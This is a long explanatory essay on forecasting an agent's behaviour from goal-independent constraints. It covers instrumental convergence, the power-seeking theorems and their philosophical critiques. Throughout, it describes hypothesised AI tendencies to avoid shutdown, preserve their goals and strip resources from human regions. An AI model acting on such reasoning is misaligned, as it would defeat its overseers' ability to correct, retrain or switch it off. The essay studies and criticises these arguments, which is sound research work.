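# Predicting a mind's behaviour without knowing its goals

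## What it means to predict a mind without knowing its goals

Predictions about other people usually start from what they want. A shopkeeper expects customers to prefer a lower price, and a chess player expects the opponent to try to win. A forecaster may know nothing about the goals of an unfamiliar mind, such as a future AI system or an intelligent extraterrestrial. If such a mind could want almost anything, it might seem that the forecaster should give every option the same probability.

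Forecasters already predict behaviour without knowing goals when they have a record of past behaviour. *Limits of predictability in human mobility* (2010) measured how regular the movements of anonymised mobile phone users were and, from their trajectories alone, found a potential predictability of 93%. Nobody has such a record for a mind that does not exist yet or that nobody has met, so a forecaster has to look for regularities that hold across many possible goals.

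### Goals, utility and expected utility

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve another goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a person who is planning a long walk and has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. If the walker's final goal is a comfortable walk, carrying the umbrella is an instrumental goal, and the walker has no use for the umbrella on a cloudless day.

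Suppose the walker rates a dry walk with free hands at 1, a dry walk with an umbrella at 0.8 and a soaking at 0. These ratings form a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility, the average weighted by probability, of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Carrying the umbrella guarantees 0.8, so the walker takes it. If the chance of rain were below 20%, the walker would leave it at home.

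According to a companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022), expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. It holds that a decision-maker ought to choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The entry also describes four standing challenges to the theory: infinite value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. The theory puts no limit on what an agent may want, so even a person who loves getting drenched can maximise expected utility.

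Even so, one can predict that people will take umbrellas while knowing very little about their goals. A courier carrying paper documents and a musician carrying a violin would also take one on a wet day, though for different reasons from the walker's. Someone who knows only that rain is likely can expect most people to take umbrellas, but will be wrong about the few who love the rain.

### The orthogonality thesis and three routes to prediction

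In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the influential orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A highly intelligent system might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or calculating the decimals of pi.

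Bostrom concedes that a very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on whether strange goals are irrational in some deeper sense. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may fall short of full rationality and still plan superbly. Because the thesis is about what is possible, it doesn't by itself give a reason to spread probability evenly over all goals. A sand-counting intelligence may be possible and still be much less likely than one with recognisable aims.

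Bostrom describes three routes by which a forecaster might predict what a superintelligent agent will do:

- **The designers' competence.** If capable engineers set out to give a system a particular goal and succeed, the forecaster can expect the system to pursue that goal.
- **Inheritance.** A digital mind copied in detail from a human brain might keep the motives of the person it came from, unless the copying or later enhancement corrupted them.
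- **Convergent instrumental reasons.** Some objectives help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Of the three ways to predict a mind's behaviour, only the one based on convergent instrumental reasons works without knowing the mind's goal. In the other two, the forecaster learns the goal indirectly, from the engineers who designed the mind or from the human it was copied from. Bostrom calls his claim about convergent reasons the instrumental convergence thesis. He expects it to become more useful as agents become more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it.

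The limits of such a forecast are clearer when compared with a case where the goal is known. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who plays chess perhaps twice a year, says he cannot predict the former world champion Garry Kasparov's next move. Anyone who could predict every move would play at least as well as Kasparov. Yet Yudkowsky confidently predicts that Kasparov will win, because he knows Kasparov is trying to win and trusts Kasparov's ability to do so. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving to the airport can predict that they will get there without being able to predict any of the turns along the way.

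Another thought experiment, in Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises*, separates uncertainty about actions from uncertainty about results. A machine picks its chess moves at random, using exactly the probabilities that Yudkowsky would assign to Kasparov's moves. His forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both opponents, but he would still expect to beat the machine easily and lose badly to Kasparov. A move he thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the machine makes it, but probably part of a plan he has missed if Kasparov does.

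With convergent instrumental reasons, the forecaster is in nearly the reverse position, not knowing the agent's final goal but perhaps able to foresee some of the steps towards it. For example, a driver low on fuel will probably stop at a filling station wherever they are going, but it is harder to predict which one. Bostrom says explicitly that the instrumental values are predictable but the specific actions are not, since a very capable agent may find methods that no human has thought of.

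### Useful means, scarcity and coherence

Goal-independent constraints are facts about an agent's situation, history or consistency that limit its behaviour for many possible final goals. They fall into three families. The first is convergent means. The second is scarcity and selection, since every agent has limited resources, and processes such as evolution and market competition keep some behaviours and remove others. The third is coherence, or consistency among an agent's choices.

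All three appear in early work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The paper's list includes drives to model and improve oneself, to clarify one's goals and express them as a utility function, and to approximate rational economic behaviour. It also includes drives to protect that function from alteration and one's measures of success from corruption, to protect oneself from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

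Omohundro's favourite example is a machine whose only goal is to play good chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces most of the drives to one conditional each. For example, if being turned off means playing no chess, the machine should try to avoid being turned off. Bostrom's own list has five entries, and both writers recognise exceptions.

| Convergent means | Why it would help a chess-playing machine | Where the reason weakens or fails |
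|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | A machine that someone has turned off plays no chess | The goal is to be turned off, or exact copies can carry on the work |
| Keeping the present final goal | A machine with a new goal will play less chess | A visible change of goal wins the trust of others, or storing part of the goal costs too much |
| Better reasoning | Better algorithms make for better chess | Thought costs more than it returns, or the agent has reliable advisers |
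| Better technology | Efficient hardware yields more play from the same energy | The technology costs more to obtain and learn than it saves |
| More resources | More computing power allows deeper search | Acquisition is expensive, or rivals already hold what there is |

The exceptions matter for forecasting because a confident prediction would be wrong in each of them. Bostrom illustrates the exception for reasoning with the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. However, a modest goal does not always limit the resources an agent wants. An agent that maximises expected utility and wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck its count, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it valued.

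Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, made an earlier argument from scarcity in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He argued that humans and extraterrestrials could converse, if the aliens were willing, because both would think in similar ways. His premise was that all problem-solvers face the same ultimate limits of space, time and materials. A mind that has to manage scarce resources needs some way to represent objects, causes and goals, and needs to break hard problems into easier ones. He therefore expected intelligent aliens to use subgoals, memories of similar problems, planning and some method of allocating scarce resources.

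Minsky's second argument concerned the search for ideas. With a student, Daniel Bobrow, he examined the simplest possible Turing machines, which are small sets of rules for an idealised computer. Among the first few thousand, some halted at once, many erased their input and most fell into endless loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. Minsky concluded that any mind that evolves by searching through simple processes will find arithmetic long before it finds a rival to it.

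The experiment supports that conclusion for counting. Minsky only suspected that ideas about objects, causes and goals were equally hard to avoid, and called the whole argument "very weak". He also allowed that the argument might hold only for beings still concerned with survival, communication and control of the physical world. His predictions are about how a mind organises its thinking, so someone who knows that an alien plans ahead still has to guess what it is planning.

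*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a conference talk given in March 2008, illustrates incoherent preferences with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards, and other agents can profit from the inconsistency (philosophers call this a money pump). Omohundro argues that business competitors and rival species push agents towards rational behaviour by exploiting such weaknesses. These rivals can exploit only the weaknesses they have found, but an AI system able to inspect and rewrite itself would have a reason to look for all of its own. Bostrom more cautiously argues that an agent loses little by holding some inconsistent beliefs if it does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker, and it saves the effort of sorting them out.

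### Measuring how much a forecast narrows things down

To compare arguments as different as these, it helps to have a common unit. Predictive gain measures how much better a forecast does than giving every option the same probability. For a forecast that spreads its probabilities *p* over *N* options, the gain is

log₂ *N* − H(*p*), where H(*p*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

H is the Shannon entropy, the standard measure of how much uncertainty a set of probabilities leaves, in bits. A forecast gains nothing if it gives every option the same probability, and gains the full log₂ *N* bits if it is certain of one option. With two options at 90% and 10%, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, so the forecast gains about 0.53 of a possible 1 bit.

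The formula comes from scoring forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) explains that the entropy of a correct forecast gives its expected score, and that the difference between a gambler's score and a bookmaker's determines how fast the gambler's money grows under the best betting strategy. Against a bookmaker who offers even odds, a gain of 0.53 bits multiplies the gambler's money by about 1.44 per bet in the long run.

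All this holds only if the forecast is well calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 10% happen about one time in ten. Suppose a forecaster always puts 90% on one of two options and is right only 70% of the time. That forecaster scores about 0.1 bits worse than someone who gives each option 50%. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. Yudkowsky points out that a novice facing a position with 37 legal moves can be perfectly calibrated by giving each a probability of 1 in 37. This forecast gains none of the possible 5.2 bits.

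The size of a gain also depends on how the forecaster lists the options. If an agent has sixteen possible plans, eight that keep it running and eight that end in its shutdown, a forecaster who is 90% sure that it will keep itself running, but has no view about which plan it will choose within each group, again gains 0.53 bits, although a complete prediction would now require 4. If only two of the sixteen plans kept the agent running, the same 90% forecast would gain about 2.25 bits. One remedy is a scaled measure like the one in *On the visualisation, verification and recalibration of ternary probabilistic forecasts* (2011), which runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at certainty. With eight plans on each side, the forecast about shutdown scores 0.13 on such a scale. This score illustrates Bostrom's distinction between values and actions, since a forecaster can be nearly sure of the instrumental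 goal and still know little about what the agent will do.

### What the agent has to be like

We can ask how much any kind of evidence narrows prediction, and what an agent must be like for the evidence to apply to it. Critics of instrumental convergence have focused mainly on the second question.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that certain things would help an agent to reach many goals, and the second is that the agent will therefore pursue them. Thorstad accepts the first for the sake of argument and denies the second. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. An agent with several goals may refuse a useful means that an agent with a single goal would take.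 How far an agent will pursue such things is a separate question, since most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney represents ignorance of an agent's final goals by treating its utility function as randomly chosen, with no outcome favoured in advance, and finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal. The argument assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which Tarsney calls a substantive assumption. Even if the agent does, the argument may be of limited use for prediction, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the agent's final goals cannot always tell which of two options gives it more power.

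Individual items on the lists are also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, whereas Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds a bias towards preserving them even among agents with randomly selected desires. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more broadly that evolved agents have no single utility function. For example, people eat without restraint when hungry and remember their diets when less hungry.

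These objections don't apply equally to the three families. An argument from useful means assumes an agent that foresees the consequences of its actions and cares about some of them, while an argument from selection assumes much less. Omohundro extends the basic drives to committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria, but a bacterium does not work out that it must survive to reach its goals. If it behaves as though it had, that is because bacteria that behaved otherwise left fewer descendants.

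## Theorems about keeping options open

Bostrom's argument for convergent means is informal, and it leaves open how many possible final goals would favour a given means. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises part of the argument by proving that, in many simple environments, keeping options open is best for most of the goals an agent could have. Shutdown closes off every other option, so most goals in these environments also favour avoiding shutdown.

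### Rewards, patience and power

The theorems are about finite Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI where systems learn from numerical rewards. Such a process has a finite number of states and actions. At each step the agent is in one state and picks an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that number whenever it is in that state. The reward function represents the agent's final goal.

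A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. If γ is 0.5, a reward three steps away counts for an eighth of its full value. If γ is 0.99, it counts for 97%, so a γ close to 1 describes a patient agent. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy achieves the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Tarsney sees this framework as limited because an agent's final goal need not be a discounted sum of separate rewards.

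Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state *s* by averaging over many reward functions *R*:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for *R* achieves starting from *s*, and E is the average over the forecaster's assumed distribution of reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step. Without it, the result would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

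Suppose the forecaster draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state receives the same reward for ever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. An agent with three states to choose from has a power of 3/4.

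### Two rooms and a shutdown state

Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with an environment small enough to check by hand. From its starting point, the agent can enter a left room, a right room or a shutdown state, and it can't come back from any of them. Beyond its entrance, the right room has two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left room is similar, except that the agent can stay in only one of its two states. For a very patient agent with uniformly drawn rewards, power is 0.5 in the shutdown state, about 0.58 in the left room (at the state where the agent can stay) and about 0.67 in the right room.

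These figures depend on the distribution of rewards. If the forecaster were certain that the agent was rewarded only for being in the shutdown state, shutdown would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a comparison that would hold whichever distribution the forecaster started with. They take a reward function and list every way of permuting its numbers among the states. When they write that "most" reward functions favour one option over another, they mean that, for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first option as favour the second.

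The proof pairs each reward function that favours going left with one that favours going right. Everything the agent could do in the left room has a counterpart in the right room, where the agent also has an extra option. Take a reward function that makes going left strictly better, such as one that gives a reward of 1 in the two inner states on the left and 0 everywhere else. If we swap the rewards of each state on the left and its counterpart on the right, going right becomes strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many reward functions favour going right as favour going left.

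This pairing works at any discount rate, but few environments contain such exact copies. A broader theorem covers an agent so patient that it cares only about its average reward over the long run. The route to a long-run outcome doesn't affect that average, so the theorem compares only sets of long-run outcomes. In one position in the video game Pac-Man, for instance, going left means immediate death, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to go left, even though few resemble the game's real scoring.

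A move that gives an agent more power can be optimal for fewer goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move keeps three end states within reach, while another keeps only two of those three but reaches them sooner. With uniform rewards and a patient agent, the first move gives more power (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of goals. For the other two thirds, the second move is better because it reaches the best end state sooner.

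### Counting for a patient agent

In the example with two rooms, a very patient agent could settle permanently in any of four states: shutdown, one state in the left room and two in the right. If the four rewards are all different, there are 24 ways to assign them to the states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in 6. The agent therefore does better by staying on in the other 18, which is three quarters of the cases.

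This simple count slightly overstates how often shutdown is best. In the left room, the agent can also alternate between the two states and collect the average of their rewards, which is sometimes the best choice. Including this option lowers that share to about 24% if rewards are uniform. By contrast, an agent that cares only about its next reward chooses among three neighbouring states, so it enters the shutdown state a third of the time.

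A forecast that puts 75% on staying on and 25% on shutdown gains about 0.19 of a possible 1 bit. A forecast of which of the four places the agent will end up in gains nothing, because the count gives each of them 25%. All the gain therefore comes from grouping three of the four places as "staying on". If there were 99 places to settle besides shutdown, the count would put 99% on staying on and gain 0.92 bits, although it would still give every place the same probability.

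This argument applies to more than shutdown. Turner and colleagues point out that the same theorem implies a very patient robot will tend not to idle forever at the exact centre of a room. The robot may well idle somewhere, but the centre is only one of many spots. Unlike the centre of the room, shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave, so an agent that wants to end up anywhere else has to avoid it altogether.

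### The Dreamland objection

If the forecast depends on how many end states the model has, changing the model can change the forecast. Thorstad proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. The agent can move from any state to any other within it in one step. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

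Suppose Dreamland has nine states and the rooms are as before. The agent can now settle in twelve places, and the highest reward falls in Dreamland in nine twelfths of the orderings. The method that gave a 75% chance of staying on now gives a 75% chance that the agent will go to Dreamland. An outside observer might see little difference between a machine in Dreamland and one that has shut down.

Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger could easily be removed by building agents a Dreamland and telling them about it. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see how alike the sheep-counting states are and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but anyone who gives it is no longer relying on a count of states. If nine similar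 states can together deserve the weight of one, the forecaster needs a reason to weight each state in the two rooms separately.

There may be such a reason, though it doesn't come from the theorem. Many goals that people might give a machine concern things outside it, such as chess games or parcel deliveries. A running machine can affect those things in many ways, but a machine counting sheep affects them no more than an inactive one does. For such goals, it makes sense to treat Dreamland as a single outcome and the rest of the world as many. But this relies on a view about which goals are likely, and the theorem was supposed to make such a view unnecessary.

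### Avoiding shutdown and seeking power over people

A machine might resist shutdown without wanting control over anybody, so arguments that power-seeking AI threatens human existence also depend on what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue useful means so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad argues that a theorem about shutdown doesn't support the claim that AI systems would want power over humanity or pursue it to a catastrophic degree. A tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't turn off a system that was trying to take over, but it wouldn't explain why the system was trying to take over. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They offer this as an extrapolation and acknowledge that they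 do not yet formally understand when seeking power, in their sense, disempowers other agents.

In their sense, an agent has power when it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever those are. Thorstad notes that even an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek this kind of power. It is also unclear whether an agent would keep more options open by disempowering people. Gallow, too, finds a tendency to preserve options, but argues that disempowering people might close some off by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

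An older model, from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, deals with resources directly. The paper starts from Omohundro's claim that AI systems would have incentives to acquire resources. Thorstad (2024) sets out the model in detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. In the model, a universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region and divides its resources among them. Its total utility is the sum of its utilities from the regions.

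The theorems concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a plan for a region that always returns the resources the agent puts in and sometimes returns more. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, it loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there. If the extra resources would also let it achieve more elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts resources from that region in some way. If the agent cares about the region, but the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most *c*, the same conclusion holds if the gain elsewhere is greater than *c*.

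Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region contains bits that can be 1, 0 or X. The agent gains a unit of energy by burning a 1, which turns the bit into a permanently disordered X. It can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible but gives some regions more weight than others. Suppose a 1 is worth one point to the agent in the region where humans live and three points in another region. Burning a 1 in the human region loses the agent one point but gives it the energy to gain three in the other region. The agent will keep burning 1s in the human region as long as the other region has 0s left to convert.

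Benson-Tilsen and Soares did this work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that studies risks from advanced AI. According to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), the model's agents trade and cooperate only while doing so gains them more than taking resources by force or other means. They will not leave humans alone unless they intrinsically value the state of the regions where humans live. In the toy universe, even an agent that highly values the human region interferes with it, setting many of its bits to 1 and burning the rest.

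Thorstad objects that the weights come from outside the model. If designers gave the human region a large weight, the same theorems would show the agent moving resources into it. He also argues that moral philosophers have long discussed when it is acceptable to take from some to benefit others, and have proposed many limits on such trade-offs that designers might borrow.

Dreamland doesn't undermine the regional model, because the model doesn't depend on counting goals. It predicts that if an agent maximises its utility, doesn't care about a region and can gain from stripping it, the agent will almost certainly do so. A forecaster can use the model without knowing the agent's full final goal, but needs to know whether that goal covers the region and how strongly. Those facts would be the hardest to establish in a forecast about a real AI system.

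### Agents that do not act optimally

Real agents rarely find the best policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument also applies to agents that are not optimal, as long as their decision procedure is retargetable. Roughly, this means that changing the procedure's settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

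The simplest example is a version of Pac-Man with three possible endings: death by ghost, a cherry and an apple. Each setting assigns the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these endings in a different order, so there are six settings. The last column of the table shows what an agent would do if it always picked the outcome it likes least.

| Utility of death | Utility of cherry | Utility of apple | Choice of an agent that wants the most utility | Choice of an agent that wants the least |
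|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death | Cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Death |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Death |

Both agents survive under four of the six settings, even though one of them is maximally irrational. Each setting that leads to death has two distinct rearrangements that lead to survival. In general, if each setting that leads to outcome A has *n* rearrangements that lead to B, with no rearrangement counted twice, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to B as to A. The theorem does not apply to an agent that runs into the ghost whatever its settings, because that agent is not retargetable.

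Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable. Their example is the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so no change to its rewards could send it further. A better explorer could reach more rooms, and changing the rewards for a key and a sword could redirect it from one room to another. If they are right, forecasts based on counting would work better for capable systems than for weak ones, much as Bostrom expected of instrumental convergence.

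However, the forecast still depends on what the forecaster permutes. The player in Montezuma's Revenge starts with five possible actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the player will die unless it goes down. If the settings attach rewards to actions, most settings lead to death, because four of the five actions are fatal. If the settings attach rewards to where the player ends up, most of them favour going down and surviving. So even in a fixed game, a forecaster has to know whether the agent cares about its actions or their consequences. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying and less useful in practice.

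### From a count to a probability

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, whatever most permutations of those values would favour. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, both with even lower values, three quarters of the permutations favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

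Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that counting every permutation equally does not make all of them equally likely. They also note that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but argue that this may be hard to do. Thorstad thinks an intelligent system with decent, if imperfect, training could reliably learn to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity, no matter how many worse outcomes were open to it.

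Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to bring training into the theory. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. One of their examples is an agent trained to play the game CoinRun on levels that always had a coin at the far end. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end both fit what the agent did in training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

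Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it cannot reach any state it visited in training. Swapping rewards among the new states does not change what was optimal in training, so the altered goal remains compatible with training. The agent receives the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some of the other states repeatedly. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for one of these states produces a goal that favours carrying on. With *n* such states and a sufficiently patient agent, *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. If *n* is 9, the share is 90%, and a forecast based on it would gain 0.53 bits.

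To turn that share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks the goal uniformly at random from the set. They list both as simplifying assumptions that future work should examine, and CoinRun gives a reason to doubt the second. The training-compatible set doesn't limit rewards in levels where the coin is somewhere else, so an agent with a goal drawn at random from it would go almost anywhere in those levels. The actual agent instead carried over a simple pattern from training, though not the one its designers wanted.

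Neural networks learn regular patterns in other tasks too. For example, networks trained on enough worked additions can learn to add numbers they have never seen. If all the functions that fit the training examples were equally likely, we would expect a network to get every new sum wrong, because far more of these functions do that than add correctly everywhere. But training makes some functions much more probable than others, which simply counting them ignores.

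Turner has also moved away from reading the theorems as predictions about trained systems. The 2019 paper used reward functions to represent an intelligent agent's goals. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli write that they use the term loosely, and cite Turner's argument that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. Turner has since gone further and rejected using counts of possible functions to draw conclusions about what training will produce.

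To estimate a probability, a forecaster therefore needs facts about training that the theorems do not supply. The forecaster needs to know whether training produces a system with anything like a stable goal. If it does, the forecaster also needs to know how likely each training-compatible goal is, and whether the system treats its possible futures as many separate outcomes or as a few broad kinds. It also matters whether shutdown came up in training. Krakovna and Kramar's proof requires the shutdown state to be new to the agent, because only then can they swap that state's reward without affecting what was optimal in training. That step may fail for a system trained to accept shutdown, and experiments on how such systems respond are better evidence than a count.

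The probabilities of the goals can matter as much as their number. Suppose nine training-compatible goals favour staying on and one favours shutdown. If all ten are equally likely, the forecaster should put 90% on staying on. If training makes the shutdown goal nine times as likely as each of the others, the probability of staying on falls to 50%, which is no better than guessing between the two outcomes.

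## Choices of an agent whose desires are drawn at random

A forecaster who doesn't know how likely each goal is might still try to describe that ignorance precisely. Gallow and Tarsney both do this by drawing an agent's utility function at random and asking what the agent would choose. Their agents maximise expected utility but, unlike the agents in Turner's theorems, need not collect rewards step by step. Gallow, who is more sceptical than Tarsney, concludes that random desires give little reason to expect an agent to pursue most of the means on Bostrom's list.

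### Useful things and things worth pursuing

A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire. Gallow values the time it would take more than the money, and the attempt might fail. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on the time and resources it requires, the chance of success and what else the agent could do instead. Unlike Thorstad's scruples about robbing a bank, these reasons would apply even to an agent with one selfish goal.

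Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire money and technology so easily that it would usually do so. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who expects the downsides to be small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. For example, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by stopping to develop better technology. This answer is only partly convincing, because a more capable agent needs less time and energy for the same task, so acquiring money or technology first would interfere less with many goals.

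### One choice at a time

In Gallow's model, the agent assigns utilities to "worlds", which are complete ways things could turn out. The forecaster's distribution over utility functions has to meet three conditions. It gives every world the same expected utility. It makes a world's utility as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it. Under it, learning how much the agent likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much it likes the others.

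Under these conditions, an agent facing a single choice is equally likely to prefer act A or act B. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent quantities, each symmetric around the same average. The difference is therefore symmetric around zero, and as likely to be positive as negative. This holds however complicated the choice is. If the agent can either seize a power station or water a plant, the forecaster should put 50% on each, which is no better than chance.

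Even if an agent is equally likely to prefer either act in any pair, it may not be equally likely to choose each act when there are three or more. To show this, Gallow also assumes that the utilities all come from the same normal distribution (a bell curve), and that no two acts can lead to the same world, because a complete description of a world includes what the agent did. The agent is then more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. If an act might lead to any of several worlds, its expected utility is an average over them, which tends to be less extreme than the utility of a single world. An act that is certain to lead to one world is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst.

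The spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to √(Σ*P*(*W*)²), where *P*(*W*) is the probability that the act leads to world *W*. This square root is 1 for an act sure to lead to one world and 1/2 for an act with equal chances of leading to four. When an agent chooses between one sure act and two four-world acts, the sure act is best about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. Predicting with these probabilities gains 0.013 bits, of a possible 1.585, over treating the three acts as equally likely. In Gallow's own example, the probabilities are 38%, 33% and 29%, and the gain is about 0.009 bits.

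The bias can't grow much larger. Gallow proves that an agent choosing among *n* acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of choosing any given one, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. The chosen act must beat *n* − 1 rivals, but it has an even chance against each, and beating one makes it more likely to beat the next. No act can be best more than half the time, because it beats any given rival only half the time. For three acts, the sharpest possible forecast is therefore 50%, 25% and 25%, which gains 0.085 bits.

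This bias doesn't clearly favour anything on Bostrom's list. Gallow points out that an agent can't foresee what it will choose once it has improved its own reasoning, so self-improvement seems to leave more to chance. The future might also be less predictable if a novel and disruptive agent survives than if it destroys itself. A future without people might be easier to predict, but the outcome of a plan to eliminate them would depend on how they responded.

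### Several choices in a row

Bostrom's argument is mostly about things an agent acquires now to use later, so sequences of choices are a better test of it. Gallow imagines an agent that sees one prize a day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are ten prizes and the agent has to take the last one if it has turned down the rest. If the forecaster draws the utility of every prize from the same distribution, the first prize has a one in ten chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent waits on the first day with a probability of 90%. This forecast gains 0.53 of a possible 1 bit.

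Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should plan ahead. A "resolute" agent adopts the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will want to do later and chooses now on that basis. They can behave differently when they expect to be tempted away from a plan, as Ulysses did before he heard the Sirens. Gallow finds that both tend to wait for later prizes. The resolute agent tends to wait because most of its available plans begin that way, and the sophisticated agent because it compares today's prize with the best of all the others. In more complicated cases, one may have a stronger bias toward waiting than the other.

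The same reasoning produces a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can keep its present desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires lets it choose the better of two outcomes, while changing them leaves only one. The bias remains even if the agent cares whether its desires change, so that *a* with new desires counts as a third outcome. If the utilities of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two times in three, and a forecast that uses this gains 0.08 bits over even odds.

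Gallow also describes an exception, an agent that wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want to press the right button instead, and pressing the right button restores the original desire. If this agent protected its goal, it would never press the left button.

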